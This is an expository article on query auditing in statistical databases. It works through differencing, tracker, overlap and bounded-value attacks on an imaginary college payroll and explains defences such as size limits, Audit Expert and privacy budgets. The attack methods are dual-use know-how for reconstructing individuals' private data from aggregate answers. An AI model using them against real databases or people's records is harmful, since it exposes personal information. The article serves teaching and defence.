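# Query auditing, tracker attacks and the limits of judging each disclosure against past disclosures

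## How harmless answers combine into a disclosure

A statistical database holds records about individuals and answers questions about groups, such as counts, totals and maximums, but should not reveal any one record. A national census is the usual example. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) describes a hospital database where physicians can read a patient's whole file, while health researchers get only counts and averages drawn from the same files. Refusing every question from the researchers would protect patients, but it would also withhold statistics that have good uses.

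Group figures are calculated from individual records, and someone who collects enough figures can sometimes work out what a record contains. Query auditing is one family of defences against this. Before answering a question, the system checks whether the new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal protected information about someone. Computer scientists have studied the problem, and ways of getting around each defence, since the 1970s. In *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982) set the goal as a database from which no sequence of questions is enough to infer protected information about any individual. That goal is demanding because answers that are harmless on their own can disclose such information when combined.

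### Subtracting one total from another

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, work with an imaginary college that has twelve employees. A questioner (whoever asks the questions, and may combine the answers) wants to find out the salary of one of them, Dodd. The questioner already knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science, and asks four things:

| Question | Answer |
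|---|---|
| How many employees are there? | 12 |
| How many are there, leaving out female professors of computer science? | 11 |
| What do all employees earn in total? | $194,000 |
| What do they earn in total, leaving out female professors of computer science? | $179,000 |

The two counts show that the college has exactly one female professor of computer science, who must be Dodd. The two totals differ by $15,000, which is her salary, even though every question in the table was about at least eleven people. A differencing attack like this one finds a person's value by subtracting the answers for two groups that differ only by that person.

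The attack works just as well on large groups. In Wu's lecture notes *Reconstruction Attacks* (2021), an employer asks its health insurer how many staff who joined before a certain date have a stigmatizing condition. The answer is 417. The employer moves the date forward by one day, and the answer becomes 418. If only one person joined on the added day, the employer has learned that this person has the condition. Withholding small counts would not have prevented this. People also propose encrypting the data, but that would not have helped either, because, as Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, the leak comes from the database operating correctly.

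Subtracting one answer from another is the easiest way to combine them, but there are others. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, imagine nine political donors and a database that gives only the total donated by everyone who shares some attribute: an industry, a political leaning, a region, or a level of favour with the administration. That makes twelve groups of three donors each. Together, the twelve totals determine all nine donations, even though no two groups differ by a single person and so no single subtraction isolates anybody.

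The first donor's gift is *a*, in thousands of dollars. The sugar industry donors gave a total of 120, and the northeastern donors gave 90. The two groups share two donors, and the first donor is the third northeasterner, so the remaining sugar donor must have given *a* + 30. More subtractions express every other gift in terms of *a*. The three donors with the least favour gave 330 − 5*a*, 144 − 2*a* and 240 − 2*a*, and the database gives their total as 174. So 714 − 9*a* = 174 and *a* = 60, which means the first donor gave $60,000. The other eight gifts can be calculated from that.

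### Exact and partial compromise

The group of records that a question selects is its query set. In the Dodd example, the query sets had twelve and eleven members. A compromise happens when the questioner can deduce an individual's protected value exactly. Dobkin and colleagues define this more precisely. The answers compromise a person if that person's value is the same in every possible database that would have produced those answers, and the questioner did not know the value at the start. This definition doesn't depend on the questioner's skill at algebra.

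In a partial compromise, the questioner narrows the value down, or makes some value much more probable, without determining it exactly. Adam and Wortmann illustrate the difference with a snooper who knows that Mr. X is 42 and works for a company called ABC. The snooper asks the hospital database how many male patients of 42 work for ABC. If the answer is 1, that patient is Mr. X. The snooper then asks how many male patients of 42 who work for ABC have schizophrenia. An answer of 1 is an exact compromise, while an answer of 0 is a partial one because it rules out only one diagnosis.

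For numerical values such as incomes, Adam and Wortmann say that a partial compromise occurs when the questioner can make an estimate with a variance below a threshold. The database's administrator chooses the threshold based on how sensitive the data are, and it can't be derived mathematically. Much of the early theory avoids this choice by covering only exact compromise. That makes the theorems simpler, but a database that is "secure" under them may still let a questioner estimate a salary to within a few dollars.

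Whether a set of answers compromises anyone also depends on which values are possible. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give a small example with four unknowns and three answers: *x* + *y* + *w* = 1, *y* + *z* = 1 and *x* + *z* = 1. If the unknowns can be any real numbers, infinitely many solutions fit and no value can be determined. But if each unknown is 1 for a person who has a disease and 0 for a person who doesn't, the only solution is *z* = *w* = 1 and *x* = *y* = 0, so the same three answers reveal whether each of the four people has the disease.

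### Auditors and denials

An auditor is a procedure that checks whether answers, taken together, compromise a record. To do this, it needs the history of questions and replies. Dobkin and colleagues saw this as a difference from ordinary computer security. An operating system can decide whether a user may open one file without considering the user's other files, but a database has to decide on a whole question at once, and the right decision depends on what the user has already learned.

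Shmatikov distinguishes between offline and online auditors. An offline auditor receives a finished list of questions and answers and determines whether a breach has already happened. An online auditor receives the questions one at a time and must decide whether to release each answer. Given the four questions about Dodd's college, an offline auditor would report that the answers had already revealed her salary. An online auditor would release the first three answers and withhold the fourth.

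A denial, in which the system withholds an answer, may itself reveal the secret to a questioner who can work out why the system refused, even though it looks like the cautious option.

A language-model agent (a model that acts over many steps, with access to tools, data and other parties) can be in the online auditor's position. Suppose it handles a person's correspondence and has that person's medical notes on file. Messages arrive one at a time, senders can keep every earlier reply, and the agent has to decide on each reply without knowing the next message.

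### Three rules for deciding what to answer

The least demanding rule is to judge each answer alone, which takes no memory and almost no computation. The system might, for instance, refuse any question whose query set has fewer than five members, but this would have let through all four answers about Dodd's college. Refusing very large query sets as well would block those questions, but attackers soon found they could pad a forbidden group with other people until its size was acceptable, a device known as a tracker.

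A system can instead judge each answer against the history, as an online auditor does. This catches the fourth question about the college. Unlike a size limit, however, it requires the system to keep records and do a possibly heavy calculation before every reply, and it makes what someone may learn depend on what they have already asked. Someone who has obtained either the payroll total for all twelve employees or the total for the eleven can no longer get the other. Denning and Schlorer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, note that the amount of information withheld by one of the early auditors varies with the order of the questions.

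Denning and Schlorer call these two kinds of control "memoryless" and "audit-based". They add a third, "a priori" kind, in which the administrator fixes in advance a set of statistics that is safe to release as a whole. Census agencies protect their printed tables this way. It suits a publisher who knows beforehand which figures readers will want, but is less useful for a system that answers queries as they arrive.

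The remaining rule is to cap the total leaked. The system treats every answer as leaking something, measures the leak, and subtracts it from a fixed allowance called the privacy budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In practice, this requires perturbation, which means adding a random error to each answer. If the insurer's counts were each off by ten or so in either direction, 417 and 418 might come out as 425 and 409, and the employer could conclude very little about the new recruit. But the employer could recover the true counts by asking the same two questions hundreds of times, because independent errors average out, so the cap has to cover the whole series of answers.

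The best-known guarantee of this type is differential privacy. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) describe it as a promise that any sequence of outputs will be almost equally likely whether or not a given person's record is in the data. They acknowledge that this only delays the loss of privacy, because overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy "in a spectacular way" under any technique.

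This account covers limits on group size first, then auditing and its difficulties, then caps on total leakage. Researchers worked on these three rules in roughly that order, with a good deal of overlap.

### What the theory assumes

Most of the results assume, among other things, that the data do not change. Denning and colleagues state this outright, allowing no updates or deletions while an attack is in progress. A census nearly meets this assumption, since each new version is a separate database, but a payroll does not. Someone can carry out a differencing attack on a payroll by asking for the total the day before a new employee joins and again the day after. Adam and Wortmann warn that frequent new versions allow snoopers to exploit the differences in ways that are hard to foresee. Dwork and Roth say that the vast majority of work on differential privacy still considers a single, unchanging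 database.

The theory of auditing also assumes that answers are truthful. The system either gives the exact figure or refuses to answer. Work on perturbation relaxes this assumption by allowing errors, but the errors are random and the questioner usually knows roughly how large they are.

The questioner may choose each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. The snooper looking for information about Mr. X had no reason to ask about schizophrenia until the first count came back as 1. A defence that works against a list of questions written in advance may therefore fail against someone who adapts their questions to the answers.

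Theorists also assume that the questioner knows the rule in force, though administrators have not always accepted this. For economic data, the US Census Bureau has used a rule that treats a total as sensitive if *n* or fewer respondents make up more than *k* percent of it. Denning and Schlorer report that the values of *n* and *k* are usually kept secret. This secrecy may well slow an attacker down, but theorists leave it out of their guarantees because it works only until someone guesses or leaks the values.

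What the questioner knows about the people in the data is harder to determine. Adam and Wortmann consider assumptions about this crucial, and hold that a control works better the more it accounts for what each user already knows. Dobkin and colleagues include such knowledge in their definition as a list of values the questioner has from the start, and their donor example shows how much it can matter. Someone who has already heard that the first donor gave $60,000 needs only two of the twelve totals to work out another donor's gift. Subtracting the northeast's $90,000 from the sugar industry's $120,000 and adding the $60,000 gives a sugar donor's gift of $90,000. An administrator who doesn't know what that person has heard can't tell that this pair of totals is dangerous.

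## Minimum group sizes and the tracker attack, 1970–1980

In *The Tracker*, Denning and colleagues show that refusing questions about very small groups fails to keep individual records confidential in almost every statistical database. The paper opens by noting that many people who designed or used these databases in the 1970s believed the rule was enough. Their belief was somewhat reasonable, since census bureaus already avoided publishing small counts and a minimum size is about the simplest rule a system can apply.

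### Why the limit has two ends

*Getting a Personal Dossier from a Statistical Data Bank* (Hoffman and Miller, 1970) showed how an attacker could extract a person's record from a data bank that returns only counts and has no minimum group size. One of its attacks works like the one on Mr. X in the hospital database. The attacker lists enough harmless facts about a man called Richard Roe to bring the count down to 1, then adds "has been convicted of a felony" and asks again. By swapping in other properties, the attacker can learn the rest of Roe's record one yes or no at a time.

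A minimum size of five would stop this attack, because the first count is too small to release, but it would not stop another in the same article. In that one, 57 people, including John Doe, fit a shorter list of facts. The attacker asks how many of them earn over $50,000, gets 57 again, and learns that Doe does. Both counts are well above any ordinary minimum. They reveal Doe's income because a group the attacker never asked about, the people who fit the list but earn $50,000 or less, is empty. Hoffman and Miller add that this attack works in practice only when the count is fairly small, since everyone in the group has to share the property.

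Very large groups are dangerous for a similar reason, as the four questions about Dodd's college showed. In the textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982), Denning points out that a system has to refuse figures for large groups only because an attacker can subtract them from the total, not because they are sensitive in themselves. Keeping the total secret would not help, because the attacker can get it by adding the figures for any permitted group and for everybody outside that group, such as the men and the women.

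The rule therefore also needs an upper limit. Let *n* be the number of people in the database and *k* the smallest group that the system will answer about. The system answers a question only if its query set has at least *k* and at most *n* − *k* members. *k* can't be more than half of *n*, or the system would answer nothing. At the college, *n* is 12. If *k* is 2, the system answers questions about groups of two to ten people and refuses all four of the earlier questions about Dodd.

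### Padding one person with others

Jan Schlörer, who worked on medical databases at the University of Ulm, found a way around the two-ended limit. *Identification and Retrieval of Personal Records from a Statistical Data Bank* (Schlörer, 1975) described a technique that could retrieve a person's complete record despite the usual restrictions on output. It needed only a query language that allowed AND with either NOT or OR. The attacker asks about the target together with enough other people to make a permitted group, asks about the other people separately, and subtracts the second answer from the first.

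Readers can check each step against the college's full records. In Denning and colleagues' example, questions can select people by sex, department, position or salary.

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary | Political contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | $20,000 | $50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | $15,000 | $100 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 | $200 |
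| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 | $50 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | $18,000 | $0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 | $150 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | $10,000 | $20 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | $18,000 | $500 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | $3,000 | $10 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | $20,000 | $15 |
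| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 | $100 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | $3,000 | $0 |

Write *q*(*C*) for the answer to a question about the people who fit a description *C*. The answer may be a count or a total. Suppose that *C* fits only the target, and that the attacker can split it into two parts, *A* and *B*, so that *C* means "*A* and *B*". Now let *T* be "*A* and not *B*". Everyone who fits *A* fits either *C* or *T*, and nobody fits both, so *q*(*A*) = *q*(*C*) + *q*(*T*). Rearranged, this is

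*q*(*C*) = *q*(*A*) − *q*(*T*).

*T* is the individual tracker. The system answers both questions on the right if *T* has at least *k* members and *A* has at most *n* − *k*.

For Dodd, *C* is "female professor of computer science". The attacker takes "female" as *A* and "professor of computer science" as *B*, so *T* is the women who are not professors of computer science. There are five women, and four of them are in *T*, so one person fits *C*. The women earn $90,000 in total and those in *T* earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. With *k* = 2, groups of five and four are both acceptable.

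Schlörer's own version used only counts, which made it slower. The attacker guesses a salary, say $25,000, and asks how many people are in *T* or are women who earn that amount. The answer is four, the same as for *T* alone, because both women who earn $25,000 are already in *T*. This means Dodd must earn something else. With a guess of $15,000, the answer rises to five, and only Dodd can have been added.

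If *A* or *T* is too small, the attacker can add the same unrelated people to both. Suppose the college raises *k* to 5, so that it answers queries only about groups of five, six or seven people. *T* is now one person too small. The attacker adds the two men in statistics to both groups, which then have seven and six people, and asks for their totals. The answers are $128,000 and $113,000, which still differ by $15,000. Schlörer called the added group a mask.

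The individual tracker requires the attacker to know enough to single someone out. Someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science can learn that there are two such women and that one earns $15,000, but not which one. The attacker may also need to try several ways of splitting the description. Denning and colleagues estimated that this search takes about 2<sup>*m*</sup> questions for a person described by *m* characteristics, or 1,024 for ten, and the attacker has to repeat it for each new person.

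### One tracker for the whole database

Denning and colleagues removed this last inconvenience with what they called a general tracker, which is any group *T* with at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* members. *T* doesn't have to be connected with the target, and the same *T* works for every question the system refuses.

The attacker first asks about *T* and about everyone outside it, and adds the answers to get the figure for the whole database, *Q* = *q*(*T*) + *q*(not *T*). If the system refuses *C* because it has fewer than *k* members, the attacker then uses

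*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *Q*.

This works because anyone who fits *C* belongs to both of the groups in the first two terms and so is included twice. Anyone who doesn't fit *C* belongs to exactly one of them, depending on whether they are in *T*. The two terms therefore add up to the figure for everybody plus the figure for *C*, and subtracting *Q* leaves *q*(*C*).

The system has no grounds for refusing any of these questions, because every group is within the size limits. *T* has between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members, and so does "not *T*". Including the people in *C* adds fewer than *k* members to either group, so the result still has at least 2*k* members and fewer than (*n* − 2*k*) + *k* = *n* − *k*.

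At the college, with *k* = 2, a general tracker needs between four and eight members. There are seven men, so "male" will do:

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, plus any female professor of computer science | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female professor of computer science | 5 | $90,000 |

The first two rows give 12 people and $194,000 for the whole college. From the other two, the number of female professors of computer science is 8 + 5 − 12 = 1, and her salary is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. The smallest group queried in the attack has five members, more than twice the minimum.

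When *C* is too large, the attacker applies the same formula to the people outside *C* and subtracts the result from *Q*. This gives *q*(*C*) = 2*Q* − *q*(not *C* or *T*) − *q*(not *C* or not *T*). Suppose someone wants the total political contributions of everyone who is male or a professor. The college refuses because that group has eleven members. Contributions for the whole college total $1,195, and Irons is the only person outside the group. The total is $695 for Irons plus the men and $510 for the women. The refused total is therefore 2 × 1,195 − 695 − 510 = $1,185, so Irons gave the remaining $10.

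An attacker may not know whether the system refused *C* for being too small or too large. Denning's textbook recommends trying the first formula. If the system also refuses "*C* or *T*", then *C* was too large, and the attacker switches to the second formula. Five questions are enough even with the switch. The attacker needs no prior knowledge about anyone to obtain the refused figures but, as Denning notes, does need some outside knowledge to connect a figure with a particular person.

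### Raising the minimum further

A general tracker can exist only if 2*k* is no greater than *n* − 2*k*, which means that *k* can be at most a quarter of *n*. An administrator might therefore set *k* higher than that. Denning and colleagues answered with the double tracker, which works for *k* up to a third of *n*. It uses two groups, *T* and *U*, where everyone in *T* is also in *U*. *T* has between *k* and *n* − 2*k* members, and *U* has between 2*k* and *n* − *k*. For a *C* that is too small,

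*q*(*C*) = *q*(*U*) + *q*(*C* or *T*) − *q*(*T*) − *q*(*U* without those in both *C* and *T*).

The second and third terms together cover the people in *C* who are outside *T*, and the first and last cover those inside it. With *k* = 4, the college answers only queries about groups of four to eight, and no general tracker is possible. But the eight professors include all four mathematicians, so mathematicians can serve as *T* and professors as *U*. Dodd's political contributions are then 1,150 + 950 − 900 − 1,150 = $50.

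Up to these thresholds, a method is certain to work for every refused question, but a particular person may be exposed well beyond them. The mask recovered Dodd's salary with *k* = 5, when the college was answering questions about groups of only three sizes. Schlörer later turned that trick into a general method, the union tracker. The attacker keeps a few permitted groups with no members in common, finds one that doesn't contain the target, and asks about it with and without the target added. Denning's textbook gives the limit as *k* = *n*/2 − *g*, where *g* is the size of the largest set of people that no question can tell apart. In a database of 1,000 people where *g* is 3, an attacker could use this method even if the system answered only questions about groups of 497 to 503.

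Allowing only one group size would rule out padding, since a padded group is always larger than the padding, but it still wouldn't protect anyone. Dobkin and colleagues studied questions about groups of a fixed size, and Denning's textbook gives a small case where the size is three. In the college example, someone could use the same method by asking for the total salary of each possible trio from Dodd, Adams, Grady and Lord. In thousands of dollars, the three trios that include Dodd earn 45, 38 and 28, and the trio without her earns 33. The first three totals add up to 111 and count Dodd three times and everyone else twice. Subtracting twice the fourth total, 66, leaves 45, which is three times Dodd's salary, so she earns $15,000. The trios share most of their members, so an obvious next idea was to limit such overlap.

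### How often trackers exist, and how hard they are to find

Denning and colleagues proved that the special kind of group this attack needs, a general tracker, is not rare in practice. When the people in a database are sorted into classes, and a question can select any class or combination of classes, the database has a general tracker if there are at least 2*k* + 1 classes and at least 4*k* people.

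The proof starts with exactly 4*k* people, chosen to include at least one from each of 2*k* + 1 classes that together cover the database. Some of these classes together contain exactly half of the chosen people, because whenever at least 2*k* + 1 positive whole numbers add up to 4*k*, some of them add up to exactly 2*k*. So many numbers with so small a sum must include enough ones to fill any gap the larger numbers leave. Let *T* be everyone in those classes. It contains 2*k* of the chosen people and perhaps some of the *n* − 4*k* others, so its size is between 2*k* and 2*k* + (*n* − 4*k*) = *n* − 2*k*, which makes it a general tracker.

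A single field can be enough to provide a tracker. The college's salaries take seven different values, and with *k* = 2 the theorem requires only five classes. "Earns $15,000 or less" selects five people and would have worked as well as "male".

Only some databases with fewer classes have a general tracker. In a database of eight people with *k* = 2, for example, a tracker must have exactly four members. If the classes have one, one, one and five members, every combination has at most three people or at least five, so there is no general tracker. If there are two classes of four, either class is a tracker. Schlörer found another sufficient condition, that the largest class has no more than *n* − 4*k* members. Someone who adds such classes to a group one at a time, and stops on reaching 2*k* members, will have no more than *n* − 2*k*.

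Databases of real people tend to meet these conditions because people differ in many ways. Schlörer took 100 records at random from a medical database and found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of them. This was a small sample from one database, but the theorem requires much less variety than that. For a minimum group size of 50, it requires 101 classes, and ten yes-or-no characteristics can define up to 1,024. Denning and colleagues note the irony that the same variety makes a database worth studying.

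An attacker still has to find a tracker without seeing the records. Schlörer calculated that, if all the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99 percent of the groups a question could select are trackers. Most combinations of many small classes include about half the population, which is the right size for a tracker. Real categories are less even, and a real attacker would start with short descriptions, so the figure is a rough guide to how often a guess would succeed.

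In 1980 Denning and Schlörer published a method for finding a tracker without relying on luck. As Denning's textbook describes it, the attacker starts with one group that is too small to be a tracker and another that contains everybody. The attacker then adds members to the first and removes members from the second, as in a binary search, until one of them has between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, so going from a thousand classes to a million only about doubles the number of questions. When they tried the method on a medical database, one or two questions were often enough.

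### Attempts to repair the rule

Since trackers depend on combining descriptions freely, a system might accept only descriptions joined by AND, such as "female and professor", and reject OR and NOT. Denning and colleagues did not think this promising, because an attacker can rebuild the missing figures by adding and subtracting simpler ones. At the college, with *k* = 2, someone may ask for the total salary of everyone in computer science (five people, $51,000), of its professors (two, $35,000) and of its students (two, $6,000). Subtracting the last two totals from the first gives $10,000, which must be the salary of the one remaining person, the department's administrator, Grady.

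Another repair was to make the system check for the subtraction before answering. Denning and Schlörer observe that the upper size limit already does this for one case, since it amounts to checking the size of the group outside the query set. Friedman and Hoffman proposed also checking other implied groups, whose figures an attacker could work out by combining the new answer with others the system might permit. But there can be many such groups. If descriptions can use AND, OR and NOT, the system has to check every combination of values for the attributes in the question, and if even one combination fits a single person, it has to refuse all questions that use those attributes together. Sex, department and position make 18 combinations at the college, and eight of them fit exactly one person, so the college would have to refuse every question that used all three attributes.

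Partitioning is safer. The administrator divides the people into fixed blocks, none with only one member, and the system answers questions only about whole blocks or combinations of them. No sequence of questions can then isolate anything smaller than a block. However, the blocks cut across groups that researchers care about. If the two professors of computer science, Adams and Dodd, form a block, the college cannot release a total for women, because that total would include only one of them. The administrator also has to rearrange the blocks as people join and leave.

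In *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), Denning traces all these attacks to the questioner's ability to choose exactly whose records go into each answer. A size limit forbids some groups but leaves this control almost intact, because an attacker can still choose two permitted groups that differ only by the person being targeted. Denning proposed calculating each answer from a random sample of the group instead.

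Raising the limit takes some of that choice away from everyone, including researchers, and makes the database useless for most research before it makes the records secure. In a hospital database of 1,000 patients, a minimum of 250 would prevent researchers from asking about any disease that fewer than a quarter of the patients have. Even this limit is probably too strict for most statistical work, according to Denning's textbook, and general trackers can still exist there. Blocking the double tracker would take a minimum of 334, which leaves less than a third of the possible group sizes available, and individual and union trackers may still work beyond that.

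Denning and colleagues concluded that complete secrecy for individuals is incompatible with exact statistics about arbitrary groups, so designers would have to give up some of one or the other. In 1989 Adam and Wortmann reported a consensus that getting around size limits was "straight forward and cheap". Nobody took this as a reason to drop the limits, which take almost no effort to apply and stop the crudest attacks, such as the one on Richard Roe. In her textbook, Denning treats them as the minimum that any statistical database needs.

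Hoffman and Miller had suggested in 1970 that a system should also monitor its use by logging all requests and looking for unusually heavy use, runs of very similar questions, or too many small counts. They warned that an attacker could hide the revealing questions among ordinary ones. Trackers made such an attacker even harder to spot, because the attack on Dodd never produced a small count and needed only a handful of questions, most of which an honest researcher might have asked.

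## Checking each question against the record, 1976–1989

The attacks on the college relied on groups that shared most of their members. In a paper submitted in 1976 and published in 1979, Dobkin and colleagues examined what happens if a system refuses any question whose group overlaps too much with an earlier one. This was one of the first defences to use the history of answered questions, since the system has to keep a list of the groups it has already answered about.

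### Limiting the overlap between groups

The rule requires every group to have at least *k* members and any two groups to have no more than *r* members in common. Reiss (1979) worked with the same two restrictions in *Security in databases*. These restrictions block the original attack on Dodd because all eleven people in the attack's smaller group also belong to its larger one.

An attacker can still get the salary by choosing groups more carefully. Suppose that *k* is 3, *r* is 1, and the attacker can ask about any group:

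| Group | Total salary |
|---|---|
| Adams, Baker, Cook | $60,000 |
| Engel, Flynn, Grady | $50,000 |
| Adams, Engel, Dodd | $53,000 |
| Baker, Flynn, Dodd | $52,000 |
| Cook, Grady, Dodd | $50,000 |

No two groups share more than one person. Together, the last three groups include everyone from the first two once, and Dodd three times. The last three totals add up to $155,000 and the first two to $110,000, so the difference of $45,000 is three times Dodd's salary. Dobkin and colleagues gave this construction for any *k*, using 2*k* − 1 questions and a database of at least *k*² − *k* + 1 people.

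Five is the smallest number of questions that can work here. To isolate Dodd, the attacker adds some totals and subtracts others, perhaps after multiplying them, and everyone except Dodd has to cancel out. People cancel only if they appear in at least one group that the attacker adds and at least one that the attacker subtracts. Take any subtracted group. All of its members, of whom there are at least *k*, must also appear in added groups, and each added group can contain at most *r* of them, so there must be at least *k*/*r* added groups. Similarly, everyone in an added group except Dodd must appear in subtracted groups, which requires at least (*k* − 1)/*r* of those. The attacker therefore needs at least (2*k* − 1)/*r* questions. If the attacker already knows *l* people's values, those people don't have to cancel, and the minimum falls to

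(2*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r*.

This assumes that *l* is less than *k* − 1, since someone who knows all but one of the values in a group needs only one total. Dobkin and colleagues proved a lower figure, 1 + (*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r*, because they counted only the groups needed to cover the first group's members a second time. The fuller count can't be improved when *r* is 1, because their own attacks need only 2*k* − 1 questions if the attacker knows nothing beforehand and 2*k* − 2 if the attacker knows one value.

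A system can therefore rule out exact compromise by limiting how many questions each person may ask. With *k* = 20, *r* = 2 and *l* = 4, the formula gives 17.5, so the system can safely answer 17 questions from one person and must then refuse all others from that person permanently. Without such a limit, the rule offers little protection. Adam and Wortmann judged that, for typical values of *k* and *r*, an attacker could in practice ask as many questions as needed.

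Making *k* much larger than *r* raises the number of questions an attacker needs, but it also reduces the number of groups the system can answer about. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients sets the minimum group size, *k*, at 250 and the maximum overlap between groups, *r*, at 1. An attacker with no prior knowledge would need at least 499 questions, but the hospital can answer at most four. Five groups of 250 would have 1,250 members, counting repeats, and the ten pairs of groups could share at most ten people, so the groups would have to cover at least 1,240 different patients. The limit would still be four with a million patients and a minimum of 250,000, because it depends on *k* as a fraction of the database.

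The hospital's records are safe from exact compromise only because the hospital releases almost nothing. The rule also stops it from publishing a figure for all patients alongside one for patients who had a particular treatment, because the second group lies inside the first. The rule forbids such pairs even when no one could use them to learn about an individual.

### How Audit Expert works

Chin and Ozsoyoglu designed a system, Audit Expert, that works out which individual values the answers determine. Earlier proposals for auditing relied on people reading the logs.

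Audit Expert handles sums. It treats each answered sum as an equation and records it as a row of zeros and ones, with a column for every person and a 1 for each member of the group. Suppose the system covers four people from the college and has answered three questions:

| Adams | Dodd | Grady | Lord | Total salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $35,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $25,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $13,000 |

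Subtracting one row from another gives a new equation, which the questioner could also work out. The system uses such steps to simplify the record until each row starts with a 1 in a column where every other row has a 0. Here it subtracts the third row from the second, and then the new second row from the first:

| Adams | Dodd | Grady | Lord | Total salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $23,000 |
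| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | $12,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $13,000 |

If any combination of the answers determined someone's salary, this reduced record would have a row whose only non-zero entry was in that person's column. It has no such row, so all three answers were safe.

Next, the questioner asks about Adams and Lord. The row for this question, 1, 0, 0, 1, is already in the record, so the questioner could have calculated the answer of $23,000. The system therefore gives the answer and stores nothing new.

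The next question is about Adams and Grady, whose row is 1, 0, 1, 0. Subtracting the first row of the record leaves 0, 0, 1, −1, and subtracting the third leaves 0, 0, 0, −2, so only Lord remains. The answer would be $30,000, and subtracting $23,000 and $13,000 would give −$6,000, which is −2 times Lord's salary. The questioner would learn that Lord earns $3,000 and could then calculate the other three salaries, so the system refuses. It uses only the groups, not the salaries, to make this decision, so the refusal reveals nothing about the salaries.

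All five questions are about pairs that share at most one person, so an overlap rule with *k* = 2 and *r* = 1 would treat them alike. Three such questions can be enough for a compromise, so a system that relied on the rule would have to stop after two, while Audit Expert answers four.

### What the check costs

Chin and Ozsoyoglu could fit an unlimited history of questions into finite storage because the reduced record never has more rows than columns. To check a new question, the system may have to subtract up to *n* rows with *n* entries each, where *n* is the number of people in the database. In *Auditing Interval-Based Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues therefore give the number of steps per question as proportional to *n*². That is roughly a million steps for a database of 1,000 people and a trillion for a database of a million. Chin and Ozsoyoglu recommended the method for small databases.

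Checking takes less computation when the questions are restricted. Adam and Wortmann describe a 1984 version for questions about everyone within a range, such as all patients between two ages. The computation needed for a check grows only in proportion to *n*, as long as fewer than *n* questions have been asked. A later paper, *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise*, recommended using Audit Expert in a static mode instead of auditing users' questions as they arrive. The static mode takes so much less time and storage that the method becomes usable for large databases.

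Chin and Ozsoyoglu also proved that releasing as much information as possible without a compromise is an NP-complete problem, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Audit Expert instead answers any query that is safe at the time, even if answering a trivial one means refusing a more useful one later.

### Why the values must be unbounded

When the values being summed could be any real number, Audit Expert refuses a question if and only if the answer would determine somebody's value. In the example, the first three totals would be the same if Lord and Dodd each earned $1,000 more and Grady and Adams each earned $1,000 less. They would also be the same if the change were a million dollars, so they put no limit on any individual salary. An adjustment like this exists whenever the reduced record has no row for one person alone, which the system can check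 by solving linear equations.

This reasoning fails if the questioner knows that the values have limits, as in the disease example, where every value was 0 or 1. A lower limit alone can help the questioner. No salary at the college is negative, and Grady and Lord earn $13,000 between them, so Lord earns between $0 and $13,000. The second row of the reduced record shows that Dodd earns $12,000 more than Lord, so Dodd earns between $12,000 and $25,000.

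Li and colleagues give a more serious case. Audit Expert would release two of a company's sales totals, 200 units for models A and C together and 4,200 for models A and B together. Since sales can't be negative, A sold at most 200 units and B sold between 4,000 and 4,200, a range of less than 5 percent of B's actual sales.

An attacker who knows the limits on the values may also need fewer answers. *AuditLock* (2026) describes simulated attacks on sets of 200, 400 and 800 labels, all between −1 and 1. A standard method that ignored those limits needed as many exact answers as there were labels, while a method that used the limits recovered every label in every trial with 40 percent fewer answers.

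Later researchers therefore dropped the assumption of unbounded values, and found that exact checking becomes computationally hard when every value is 0 or 1. Audit Expert is also restricted to sums, so its equations don't cover medians. Dobkin and colleagues showed that if all the values in a database of at least seven people are different, a questioner who can ask for the median of any five people needs at most 11 questions to determine someone's value.

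### What the log cannot contain

Even for unbounded sums, the guarantee holds only if the questioner acts alone and knows nothing except the answers, and the database doesn't change. Suppose one person asks for the total salary of Adams and Dodd and that of Dodd and Grady, while a second person asks for the total of Adams and Grady. A system that keeps a separate log for each person answers all three questions, and the two people can then pool their answers to calculate all three salaries.

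A single log for everybody would prevent this, but honest researchers would be refused answers because of other users' queries. In a database of *n* people, all users together could get at most *n* − 1 independent totals, because one more would determine everyone's value. Any further answers would be combinations of the ones they already had. Adam and Wortmann considered it infeasible for auditing to account for users working together.

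Outside knowledge can lead to disclosure even sooner. Adams knows his own salary, so he could work out Dodd's from the first answer in the example. Audit Expert can allow for this if the administrator knows that Adams is asking and adds a row with a single 1 in his column. Adam and Wortmann rated the method's robustness as low because it releases totals for groups of only a few people, where a little outside knowledge can be enough to work out someone's data.

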